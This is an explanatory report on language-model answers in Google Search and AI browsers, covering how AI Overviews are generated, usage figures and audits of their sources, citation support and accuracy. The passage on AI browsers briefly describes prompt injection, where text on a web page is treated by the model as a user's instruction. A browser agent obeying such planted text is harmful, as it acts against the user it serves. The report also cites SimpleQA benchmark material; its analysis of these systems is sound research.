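# Large language models in search engines and browsers: how people rely on their answers, and what follows for safety

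## How language models came into search and browsers, and how they produce answers

For most of the web's history, search engines responded to a query with a list of links. Since 2023, the large search companies have also shown direct answers beside or above the list, written by a language model in response to each query. The term *AI answer* covers any such passage, whether it appears on a results page, in a chat view or in a browser panel. Google, by far the most popular search engine, shows an AI answer called an *AI Overview* above its ordinary results for many queries, without the user asking for it. It also offers *AI Mode*, a conversational view in which the whole reply is an AI answer with links.

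AI answers now reach billions of people, and some of those answers are wrong. How much a wrong answer matters depends on whether people read it, believe it, check it or act on it. *Overreliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and a check was possible. This section explains how AI answers are produced and how they came to reach so many people, which helps in judging whether people overrely on them.

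### Ranked results and language models

A search engine does most of its work before a user enters a query. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. The engine stores the copies in an index, along with signals such as each page's topic and how fresh it is. When a query arrives, the engine looks up candidate pages and ranks them by how well they fit the query, which other sites link to them and how recent they are, among other factors. The results page lists the top-ranked pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a line or two from the page itself. The search company has written none of this text. The reader can see who published each page, then open one and judge its content. A click on an unpaid result that leads to another website is called an *organic click*. A search after which the user clicks on no result is called a *zero-click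 search*.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. In training, developers use the model to predict tokens across an enormous body of text and adjust its numerical parameters, called weights, to reduce the errors. They then train it further on examples and ratings to answer questions helpfully.

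That procedure does not include looking up facts. After "The capital of France is", a model gives nearly all the probability to "Paris" because its training text contained the fact many thousands of times. If a user asks for the birth date of an obscure botanist, the model computes probabilities in the same way, and the most likely continuation may still be a correctly formatted date in a confident sentence, because that is what tends to follow such a question. The date may be invented, which is usually called hallucination. Developers can train models to decline when they are unsure, with partial success, but the same calculation produces both right and wrong answers, and they read alike.

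The weights are also out of date from the day training ends. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, describes the knowledge in them as static, undated and impossible to audit. The standard remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system fetches documents relevant to the question and the model writes its answer from them. Google also calls this grounding.

### One query through an AI Overview

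Google's current guide for website owners includes the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Suppose someone types it into the ordinary search box.

Google's systems determine whether a search gets an AI Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview should add something to the ordinary results, and the systems should have high confidence in its quality. The lawn question is a good candidate because a useful answer draws on several pages and doesn't depend on breaking news. Google tries to keep overviews away from explicit or dangerous topics and from *data voids*, queries on which so little reliable material exists that a few pages can determine the answer. It sets a higher standard for sources on questions that bear on health or money. In spring 2026, Google told site owners in *AI features and your website* that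 overviews often do not appear, so the activation rate, the share of searches that get an AI answer, is well below 100%.

Google described the next steps in a November 2026 document, quoted at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026). The search engine ranks pages for the query as it always has. The system then checks that the top results are relevant and passes snippets from them to the model as the basis for the overview. A snippet can leave out a condition stated elsewhere on the page, such as that a herbicide is safe on one kind of grass but kills another.

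The model may also run searches of its own to find more pages, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In the lawn example, Google lists searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent weeds. The choice of searches determines much of what the answer covers. These three will produce an answer about chemical treatment, non-chemical treatment and prevention, but none covers the fact that some weeds are harmless, which a gardener might have wanted to know.

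A version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, now writes the answer. It takes the question and the retrieved text as input, but it can also draw on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. A single sentence can combine both sources. In the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's account of an early study of four AI search engines, the researcher Nelson Liu said it was unclear how often the models relied on the text they had retrieved and how often they departed from it to generate their own content.

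Google writes in its 2025 document that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate' in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because it designed them to show only what good web results support. On a help page for users, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, it also warns that they "can and will make mistakes". These statements are compatible because retrieval reduces fabrication but doesn't rule out errors from bad sources or misreadings of good ones.

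According to Google, the model writes the response from the retrieved results and then cites pages that support it, a step Google calls corroboration. A link therefore marks a page that the system has matched to a statement, but the statement may have come from elsewhere. The links also do not list everything the model was given. Google's systems choose which links to display by weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

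Suppose our gardener reads in the finished overview that a weedkiller should be spread in midsummer, when the right season is spring. The linked page may be wrong and the model may have reported it faithfully. The model may also have misread a correct page, or filled in the season from its weights because no retrieved page mentioned one. *Claim fidelity* is a measure of whether the pages cited in an AI answer support each statement in it. A faithful report of a wrong page passes this test even though the advice is false, and a true statement fails if the linked pages don't support it. A system can therefore do well in studies of accuracy and poorly in studies of fidelity, or the reverse.

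After further checks, Google places the overview at the top of the page and shows its links as small icons in the text, grouped cards or a carousel. 9to5Google (2024) noted at the launch that this pushes the ordinary links down, sometimes out of view. The usual layout shows the beginning of the overview and a "Show more" button.

### How AI Mode and AI browsers differ

AI Mode has its own tab, beside Images and Videos, and gives prose in place of the ranked list. It has the same components as AI Overviews, but its fan-out is far wider. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president for knowledge and information, put it at tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches for one request. Besides web pages, the model draws on shopping data and on the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. It also keeps track of the conversation,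 so if a user compares cats and dogs and then asks "Which one lives longer?", the answer is about cats and dogs. Because the models and methods can differ, AI Mode and an AI Overview may give different answers and links for the same query.

When Google introduced AI Mode, it described training that rewards the model for statements likely to be accurate and supported by its inputs. Google also warned that the answer can change with how a question is framed, giving the example of "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" It said an answer may also lean one way if most web content on the topic does.

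The quality of the retrieved pages is in some dispute. Google says its AI features rest on its core ranking systems. Rijo describes 2025 experiments by the agency DEJAN which suggested that AI Mode draws on FastSearch, an internal retrieval layer that returns results faster than full ranking does, but of lower quality. FastSearch became publicly known through United States antitrust filings. Google has not confirmed that AI Mode uses it, and outsiders can show only that this is plausible, because they have to infer it from the answers.

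An *AI browser* has a built-in language model that reads the open page and answers questions about it. The page is whatever the user has open, such as a shop, a forum thread or a contract, and no ranking system has picked it for quality. The answers are in one respect easier to check than an AI Overview, because the source is already on the screen. A *browser agent* also acts for the user, for example by clicking, typing and opening pages. According to Google's guide for site owners, such agents may work from screenshots, the tree of elements that the browser builds from a page's code, and the accessibility tree, a simplified description of buttons and labels that screen readers for blind people also use. Strangers wrote much of this material, which makes prompt injection possible, where the model wrongly treats text in a page as an instruction from its user.

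### From quoted snippets to one merged search

Search pages answered questions before language models wrote the answers. In 2014, Google introduced featured snippets, which are boxes above the results that quote a passage from a web page word for word and link to that page. Readers could get an answer without clicking, but the words had an identifiable author. Google's help page calls AI Overviews a core feature of Search, like the knowledge panels that show facts about a person or a place. The comparison is fair for their position on the page, but it is weak on authorship because nobody had published the text of an AI Overview before the user searched.

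In February 2023, Microsoft added Bing Chat to its search engine, Bing. The chat function used an OpenAI language model that searched the web and wrote its own replies with references. Google announced a test version of its own feature, the Search Generative Experience, in May 2023. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026) says this feature is now called AI Overviews. Google launched it generally in the United States in May 2024.

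For a week or two, users shared absurd AI overviews from Google, the best known of which recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. Google (2024) acknowledged "odd and erroneous overviews" but said that a very large number of the screenshots were fake. According to 9to5Google, the company's fixes were largely restrictions. Google cut back on satire and humour as sources, limited the use of forum posts and other user-generated content where it could mislead, and stopped showing overviews for queries where they had proved less helpful. The reliability of AI answers therefore depends partly on when the company chooses not to show one.

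AI Mode began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers. According to PPC Land, it opened to all users in the United States on May 20 and expanded to more than 40 countries and 35 new languages in October. AI browsers arrived over the same period. Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, released its browser Comet in July 2025, Google built Gemini into Chrome for users in the United States in September, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October.

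During 2026 Google joined AI Overviews and AI Mode. In May the company announced in *A new era for AI Search* that users everywhere could ask a follow-up question directly from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, with the context of the first search carried over. It also introduced a search box that accepts open Chrome tabs as input, and "information agents" that monitor a subject in the background. In July Google's chief executive told investors that AI Overviews and AI Mode were now one search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By November Haynes (2026) was describing traditional search as part of the merger too, in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*.

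Google also made smaller changes without announcing them. In *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, Kerns (2026) reported in August that some overviews on desktop computers now appeared fully expanded, with a text box labelled "Ask anything" that leads into AI Mode. Users previously had to click "Show more" to see that box.

Google has changed the model that writes the answers about as often as the layout. According to Rijo, AI Mode started on a version of Gemini 2.0, then moved to Gemini 2.5 in May 2025, Gemini 3 Flash in December and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. By August 2026 observers disagreed about which model most people were getting. In November Google updated Search with what Schwartz calls Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google also removed the model's name from the AI Mode header that month.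 A test from 2025 therefore measured a system that Google has since replaced, perhaps more than once, and its error rate may be too high or too low for today's answers.

### What the user numbers measure

Google said at its developer conference in May 2026 that AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion (iPhone in Canada, *Google Search Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade in 25 Years*, 2026). In March 2025 it had reported "more than a billion" for AI Overviews. Google Search has over 3 billion users, according to Rediff's *AI Search Reshapes Google's Future* (2026), so AI Overviews reach most of the people who search with Google. AI Mode has grown quickly from a small base. Mohan, a Google vice president for data science, writes in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (2026) that AI Mode queries have more than doubled every quarter since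 launch and are on average three times as long as traditional queries.

*Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026 in data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic. This doesn't contradict Google's figure, which is a count of people rather than a share of searches in Similarweb's sample. Together, the two figures suggest that a great many people use AI Mode but that most of them still do most of their searching elsewhere.

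A monthly user is normally a person, or an account or device standing in for one, with at least one recorded use in a month. Someone who opens AI Mode once by accident counts the same as someone who consults it twenty times a day. Rijo puts AI Mode at more than 75 million daily users in February 2026. If it had had that many daily users and the one billion monthly users in the same month, the average monthly user would have used it on about two days out of thirty. AI Mode was growing fast between February and May, so the true average was probably higher, but even twice as many daily users would raise it only to four or five days.

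The monthly count for AI Overviews shows even less. Google's announcements give no rule for what counts as use. The count presumably includes a person who looks up a pharmacy's opening hours and scrolls past an overview to the map, as well as a person who asks whether two medicines are safe together, reads the overview and takes them both. Only the second person relied on the overview. To measure reliance, researchers need to know whether people read the answer, whether they believed it, whether they looked further, and what they did.

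Google also cites user satisfaction and search growth as signs that people benefit. It reports higher satisfaction among users of AI Overviews, and according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Pichai said in October 2026 that AI features were driving the strongest growth in search queries in five years. Repeat use is some evidence of benefit, because people would tend to leave a service that regularly misled them in ways they could notice. But these figures do not account for errors that people miss, because readers who cannot judge an answer are as satisfied with a fluent wrong one as with a right one.

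Clicks would be better evidence than head counts, because they at least show who went on to a source. Google long counted clicks from AI answers within its general search totals. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that Google began showing them separately at the start of December 2026 in Search Console, its reporting tool for site owners. Search Console gives owners data on their own sites. For Search as a whole, Pichai said in July that AI features send "billions of clicks to websites every week". *Google Search*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, estimates that Google receives 14 billion queries a day, or close to 100 billion a week. Nobody outside Google can turn Pichai's remark into a click rate without knowing how many searches produced an AI answer.

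### Exposure by default and use by choice

A person who opens ChatGPT, installs an AI browser or clicks on the AI Mode tab has chosen to consult a language model, even if they may know little about how it works. Google also shows AI Overviews to people who came for ordinary search results. According to Google's help page, users cannot turn the feature off. They can select the "Web" filter, which shows only text links, but they have to do so after each search, when the overview may already be on the screen.

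Findings about people who choose to use a chatbot may not hold for everyone who searches, because people who choose a tool differ from those who do not in age, interest and how much they already trust it. People who are shown an AI answer by default also have less opportunity to form expectations about it. They may extend to it the trust in Google that they built up over years of reading pages other people wrote.

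In March 2025 Google said that AI Mode might in rare cases "confidently present information that is inaccurate", and gave this as the reason for starting with an experiment that people had to opt into and click to reach. By May 2026 users could enter AI Mode from any AI Overview, and by August 2026 the entry point was sometimes already open on the page before they clicked anything. Goodwin attributes the growth of AI Mode in Similarweb's data to AI Overviews. If that is right, many AI Mode users arrived by typing a second question under an answer they had not requested. Continuing in this way is a more active choice than just seeing an AI answer, but a less deliberate one than seeking out a chatbot.

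Surveys have the same ambiguity. Common Sense Media's 2026 census found that 75% of American teenagers and preteens use AI answers that appear in search results. Because these answers come with the results, "use" can mean anything from glancing at the top of the page to copying the answer into homework.

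## When Google shows an AI answer, and which sources it uses

Google publishes how many people see AI Overviews each month, but not how often a search produces one, which topics get them, or which websites they draw on. Outside researchers find this out through audits, in which a program sends Google thousands of queries and saves the pages that come back.

Two large audits published in 2026 got different results for how often Google shows AI Overviews and how credible their sources are. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found AI Overviews on 67% of their US searches, and found that the overviews cited less credible websites than ordinary results did. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found overviews on only 13.7% of searches, and found that they cited more credible websites than ordinary results did. Differences in method explain most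 of the gap in rates and probably much of the disagreement about sources.

### The same queries in 2024 and 2025

Aral and colleagues compiled a fixed set of 11,372 English queries from public collections of real questions and searches. They sent the queries to Google through SerpApi, a commercial service that runs searches as if from a chosen place. The first round, in October and November 2024, covered the seven countries that then had AI Overviews. They repeated the searches in those countries in August and September 2025 and added another 236 countries and territories that autumn, for a total of 2.8 million results. Because the queries stayed the same, a higher rate of AI Overviews in the second round had to come from a change in Google's system.

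The rate at which AI Overviews appeared rose from 42% to 67% in the United States, by nearly half in the United Kingdom, and by about four-fifths in Brazil. By late 2025, AI Overviews appeared in 229 countries, and in most of those they appeared on 55% to 70% of the queries. They did not appear in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba. In Iceland, one of the most connected countries in the world, they appeared on only 7.4% of the queries.

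The 2024 round tested only seven countries, so the starting figure in the growth "from 7 to 229 countries" reflects where Google had launched the feature, not a worldwide measurement. Google began a much larger launch while that round was under way. In *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world*, Venkatachary (2024) announced on 28 October 2024 that AI Overviews would start to reach more than 100 countries that week. Growth measured from the end of 2024 would therefore have started from a much higher number. This does not affect the increases within the original seven countries.

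### Why activation rates run from 14% to 67%

Xu and colleagues instead used searches that Google listed as trending in the United States, across 19 topics. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they entered each day's trending searches in a fresh browser with no history. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 produced an AI Overview. Over half of the searches were about sport, and many were two or three words long, such as the name of a team or player.

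A third audit, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), helps in comparing the other two. In December 2025, the researchers ran 11,500 queries through Google Search and through Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Gemini model that can search the web. They also ran a separate set of trending queries. The best source on how often people's actual searches produce an AI Overview is *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study that recorded a month of browsing by 900 American adults.

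| Audit | Date | Queries | Searches with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | All Google searches by a US panel | about 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Fixed set, mostly questions, US results | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | Sample from a log of real searches | 51.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | Trending searches | 8.1% |
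| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending searches, US | 13.7% |

The largest cause of the spread in rates is the share of each study's queries that were questions. In Xu's data, queries that began with a word such as "how", "who" or "is" got an AI Overview 64.7% of the time, against 9.5% for the rest. The rate was 84.3% for "how" queries and 39.8% for "did" queries. UCLA Anderson Review gives a similar figure for question queries, 57.9%. Questions made up two-thirds of Aral's set but less than 8% of Xu's. If Xu's two rates applied to Aral's mix of queries, Xu's overall rate would be about 46% instead of 13.7%, which would close more than half of the gap with Aral's.

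Phrasing a query as a question matters less than these figures suggest. Grossman and colleagues cut 1,000 natural questions down to keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". The share that got an AI Overview fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. Rewording had a much larger effect when it changed what the person wanted. Plain product searches from Amazon got an AI Overview 17.4% of the time, compared with 92% for questions asking for advice on the same kinds of product. Most of Xu's gap between questions and other queries probably exists because people who type a team's name want a score or a website, while people who ask "how" want an explanation.

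News also affects how often AI Overviews appear. In Grossman's trending set, topics that had been trending for over five days got an AI Overview 12.7% of the time, and newer ones 4.8%. This fits Google's stated policy of limiting AI Overviews on fast-moving subjects. The policy has exceptions, however. On the day of the Artemis II moon launch, the daily rate in Xu's data rose to 32.1%.

Google also changes its threshold for showing AI answers. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low* reported that the share of queries showing an AI Overview fell from 11% to 7% during June 2024, soon after the launch errors, in data from the marketing firm BrightEdge. Any figure for how often AI answers appear therefore needs a date as well as a description of the queries.

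The Pew panel's 18% is the most useful figure for an ordinary person's exposure because it counts each search as many times as people made it. However, the researchers collected the result pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches had taken place, so some pages will have changed. Aral's repeated queries also show a steep rise during 2025, so the share is probably well above 18% now, though none of these audits measures the current figure.

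### Do political searches get fewer AI Overviews?

Xu and colleagues found that Google showed an AI answer for 7.5% of queries about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, compared with an average of 13.7%. They interpret these low rates, and the variation between topics generally, as a sign of editorial choices that Google has not disclosed. The low rates are weak evidence that Google treats politics specially, because less sensitive topics had similar rates. Climate, which was mostly weather forecasts, had a rate of 7.4%, travel 8.7% and sport 9.8%. Health, which is at least as sensitive as politics, had a rate of 26.6%. The comparison also does not account for how many of the queries in each topic were questions.

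In contrast, Grossman and colleagues saw an AI Overview 93.8% of the time when they asked what each member of the United States Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Overviews were also common for debate questions, such as whether immigration laws need reform. A third of those overviews opened with a yes-or-no answer, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's replies. Google evidently doesn't exclude politics as a whole from AI Overviews. The low rate in Xu's audit applies to political news trending that day, so caution about breaking news could explain it without any rule about politics.

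### The jump in Covid answers

In Aral's audit, the share of Covid queries that got an AI Overview rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues attribute the increase to politics. Under President Biden, the White House pressed online platforms to act against Covid misinformation. President Trump signed an order condemning and ending such efforts on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Aral and colleagues write that AI answers to Covid queries then increased "almost overnight".

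The data show a large change but not when it happened, because the two rounds of searches were almost ten months apart. The order falls within that interval, as do many other events. The Covid category has only 74 queries, or 518 searches across seven countries, so the 1% in 2024 amounts to five or six AI Overviews. The rise to 66% is far too big to be chance, but the "5600% increase" that Aral and colleagues report starts from those five or six cases, and a few more or fewer would change it greatly.

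The legal part of the argument is weaker than they present it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether the government's conduct was lawful, so it did not largely uphold the president's right to set such a policy, as they write. Trump's order applies to what federal officials may do, not to what Google shows.

In 2024, 51% of other health queries already got an AI Overview, so Covid was a marked exception. By 2025, Covid had joined the other health topics, with worldwide figures of 66% for Covid and 58% for health. The main question is therefore why AI Overviews were missing from Covid searches before. Most likely, Google had deliberately held them back on the subject and later lifted the restriction. Aral and colleagues have good grounds for saying that Google made a consequential decision of this kind without announcing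 it, but its motive is a separate question.

Google had reasons unrelated to Washington to lift a restriction. Covid news moved more slowly by 2025, and activation rose in every topic Aral measured, tripling for shopping. In March 2025, Google's *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* credited new health-focused Gemini models with improving AI Overviews on health. The same announcement mentions an expansion to thousands more health topics, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Health Overviews & Adds What People Suggest In Search* takes that line to refer to knowledge panels, so it does not settle the question.

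Politics may still have played a part. Daily records from January 2025 or internal documents from Google would be a good test, as would checking whether other subjects of the same dispute changed at the same time. Without any of these, the political explanation is one guess among several. Only half of the AI Overviews on Covid displayed references, compared with 92% of those on other subjects, and this less noticed result may matter more to readers.

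### Two ways to score a website's credibility

Aral and colleagues scored sources with Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates over 9,200 media outlets. MBFC gives each outlet a factual score based on its failed fact checks, the quality of its sourcing, how open it is and how one-sided it is. It then sorts outlets into high, medium and low credibility. The researchers combined medium and low into a single "low" category. High-credibility outlets made up a smaller share of the sources cited in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, and "low" outlets made up a larger share. AI Overviews also cited fewer left-leaning outlets and more from the right and centre.

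The merged category combines outlets with patchy records and outlets that promote conspiracy theories, so an increase in "low credibility" sources could consist entirely of the mediocre ones. Grossman and colleagues kept the tiers separate for their queries about politicians. The two lower tiers made up 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews and 10.6% in ordinary results, but the lowest tier made up just 0.5% in AI Overviews and 0.2% in ordinary results. Aral's comparison is also limited because MBFC had ratings for only about a fifth of the websites in it, so the result leaves out the rest.

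Xu and colleagues used PC1 (short for "first principal component"), a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings into a single number, chosen to capture as much as possible of what they have in common. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. PC1 can give different scores to two websites that MBFC would put in the same tier. It had scores for 60% of the links in AI Overviews and 49% of those on the first page of results. The average score was 0.732 for AI Overviews and 0.611 for the first page.

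The choice between MBFC and PC1 cannot by itself explain why the two audits disagree. Xu and colleagues scored the same links with both scales, and AI Overviews scored higher on each, by 0.106 on MBFC and 0.133 on PC1. The test isn't fully independent, because MBFC is one of the ratings that went into PC1. A third measure, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

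The definition of "ordinary results" looks more important. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 per search. Half of these led to social and video platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with only 14% of the links in AI Overviews. These platforms' low scores pull down the average for ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues, who used SerpApi as Aral did, got fewer than nine ordinary results per search, so Aral probably used a much shorter list for comparison.

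The advantage of AI Overviews mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues compared them with fewer ordinary results. The sources of AI Overviews scored 0.034 higher than the first ten links, but 0.006 lower than the first five and 0.037 lower than the top link alone. People look mainly at the top of the page, so the shorter lists are the fairer comparison for most readers. On this evidence, the websites behind an AI Overview are about as credible as the top few results it pushes down the page, or perhaps slightly less. The remaining difference between the audits may come from their queries and dates.

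### Popular websites, institutions and variety

The audits' findings also differ on whether AI Overviews favour big websites. Aral and colleagues found that they cite the thousand most visited sites more than ordinary results do, and smaller sites less. Grossman and colleagues found a slight tendency the other way overall and a much clearer one for the first source listed, which came from the thousand most popular sites in 40.0% of AI Overviews and 52.7% of ordinary searches. In Xu's audit, the five most frequent sites supplied 20% of the links in AI Overviews and 47% of those on the first page. These two audits used different popularity rankings and queries from Aral's. The citation evidence for Aral's worry that AI Overviews will concentrate traffic on a few large publishers is therefore mixed.

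Findings on government and university websites also conflict. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reports that government sites made up 6% of the citations in AI Overviews in Pew's data and 2% of standard results. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational institutions. They compared sources within the same query, so both sets of sources covered the same subject. If Pew's 2% includes searches without an AI Overview, such as those for shops and sports scores, that alone would lower it.

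Publishers can also affect whether Gemini cites them by blocking Google-Extended, which keeps their content out of Gemini's training and replies. Grossman and colleagues found 21 major publishers, among them the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that appeared regularly in Google Search but never in Gemini's citations, and all of them used the block. Google says the block does not apply to AI Overviews. Even so, AI Overviews cited blocking sites less often than ordinary search did, after the researchers allowed for popularity and type of site, and the cause is unknown.

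Aral and colleagues also found that AI Overviews were less varied in meaning than ordinary results in every topic. They used a language model to turn each sentence or bullet point in an AI Overview, and each snippet in the ordinary results, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the average distance in meaning between pairs of passages on the same page, using one minus the cosine similarity as the distance. Passages that all meant the same would score zero. AI Overviews still scored lower when the researchers paraphrased the text for a random sample of about a quarter of the queries to remove differences of style.

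This is good evidence that an AI Overview covers a narrower range of content than the results below it, but it is less clear that the Overview covers a narrower range of views. Sentences in a single answer belong to one line of explanation, while snippets come from separate pages, and an irrelevant snippet raises the variety score as much as a dissenting one. Experiments on opinion address the separate question of how low variety affects readers.

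### Sources from beyond the first page

In Xu's audit, an average of 29.8% of the websites that an AI Overview cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Fewer than a third of the cited websites were among the top five results. Someone who scrolls past an AI Overview to check it will therefore often read different publishers from the ones it cites.

The cited websites that did not appear on the page had a slightly higher average quality score (PC1) than those that did, 0.757 against 0.724, and few of them were social platforms. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for AI Overviews using a different mechanism from the one that ranks its results. Query fan-out, in which the model runs further searches, offers a simpler explanation. A page that ranks first for "lawn weeds without chemicals" may not rank at all for the query the user typed, even though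 Google could be using the same ranking system for both. An audit based only on the finished page can't distinguish between these explanations.

Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap by page instead of by website. They divided the number of pages that two lists share by the total number of distinct pages across both lists, so identical lists score 1. AI Overviews and ordinary results averaged 0.18. AI Overviews and Gemini averaged 0.11, although both run on Gemini models and search the web through Google. Overlap can also be low between ordinary search engines. In a smaller test, Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's than with those of either of Google's AI systems.

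### Does the cited page support the statement?

Xu and colleagues also checked claim fidelity with a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, on a scale that would have been impractical by hand. The model first split each AI Overview into single factual claims. One overview about the American football draft, for example, produced 13 claims, including the city, the dates and three of the television channels. The model then compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

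Of 98,020 claims, the cited pages directly supported 84.6% and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims. For example, one overview stated that Artemis II would orbit the moon, but its source explained that the craft would loop around the moon without entering orbit. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, bringing the share of claims in conflict with a cited page to 4.1%. The remaining 7.0%, such as a statement that a certain website sold Coachella tickets, did not appear in the cited text.

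Across all the overviews, 11.0% of claims lacked proper support. A typical overview contains about a dozen claims, and only 41.9% of overviews had support for every one, so most contained at least one claim that a reader could not have confirmed from the sources. Only 2.7% of overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims.

Two people checked the model's work. They found errors in 24 of the 1,379 claims it extracted, but it also missed 273 facts, so the audit never tested those. For the second step, they reviewed 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model's verdict was too generous. With only 20 verdicts per label, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 86%.

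Other features of the method also push the result up. The program did not read social media or video pages, so it counted claims that came from YouTube videos as unsupported. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a page were supported there, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Only 48% of claims about climate had support, largely because temperatures and forecasts had changed by the time the program fetched the pages.

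The audit could also understate the failure rate for readers who open only the link beside a sentence. A claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, and the median overview cited eight, so the support may be on a page those readers didn't open.

Support was strongest for health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%), which is consistent with Google's statement that it sets a higher standard where errors could do harm. But a claim can match its cited source and still be false. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet happened. It cited several pages, including a Facebook post from a satirical sports account that said he had won. A program that read the post would have counted the false claim as supported. Conversely, some of the 7.0% may be true statements that the model drew from its training.

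### The same query, asked twice

An AI Overview is easier to check if it stays the same. Grossman and colleagues tested whether it does by sending 100 queries twice at the same moment, then from different devices. They also made small edits to another 200 queries without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. They compared the lists of sources using rank-biased overlap, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to sources near the top.

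| Comparison | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same query, run twice | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Phone against desktop computer | 0.79 | 0.53 | not tested |
| Small edit to the wording | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Ordinary search was the most stable in every test. Gemini varied most from run to run, but it varied little more when a query was edited than when the same query was repeated. AI Overviews were more sensitive to wording. When the sources changed, the text tended to change too (correlation 0.62). Signed-in users may see a little less variation, since manual searches from a researcher's own account gave 0.73 for AI Overviews and 0.89 for ordinary results.

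These figures describe the models of December 2025, which Google has since replaced, but Xu's audit of spring 2026 found a similar pattern over longer periods. For the many trending queries that came up again on a later day, Google nearly always made the same decision about whether to show an AI Overview. When it showed one both times, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the overlap between the two sets of links averaged 0.16 on a scale where identical lists score 1. Some of that change is desirable, because answers should be updated as trending stories develop. But a person who goes back to check yesterday's answer to a trending query will almost always find different text, and mostly different links.

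## How often AI answers are wrong: tests on facts and on news

Measuring how often AI answers are false, and not just unsupported by their links, requires questions with established answers or judges who know the subject well. For *The New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews against a list of established answers and found that 85% were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged chatbots' answers about the news and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

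These results differ so much largely because the journalists counted missing links, altered quotations and lack of context as problems, while Oumi checked only whether each overview answered a short question correctly. On accuracy alone, the journalists found significant problems in 20% of the answers.

### How OpenAI built the test questions

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human trainers wrote them. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The trainer could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models answered it wrongly. A second trainer then answered it independently, and OpenAI dropped the question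 if the two trainers disagreed or if all their sources came from the same website.

These rules made the questions hard to answer from memory. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, got only 38% right. The questions are much easier to look up, since Wikipedia was among the trainers' sources for about 3,500 of them. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions and got about 96% right, after the researchers corrected the automatic grader's mistakes. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the questions or reference answers. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the whole set is faulty.

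AI Overviews can search the web, so the third trainer's 96% is a better comparison for them than GPT-4o's 38%. But 96% somewhat overstates how accurate people usually are, because OpenAI kept only questions that two people had already answered the same way, and a trainer doing a job will look harder than someone searching on a phone.

### How Oumi graded the overviews

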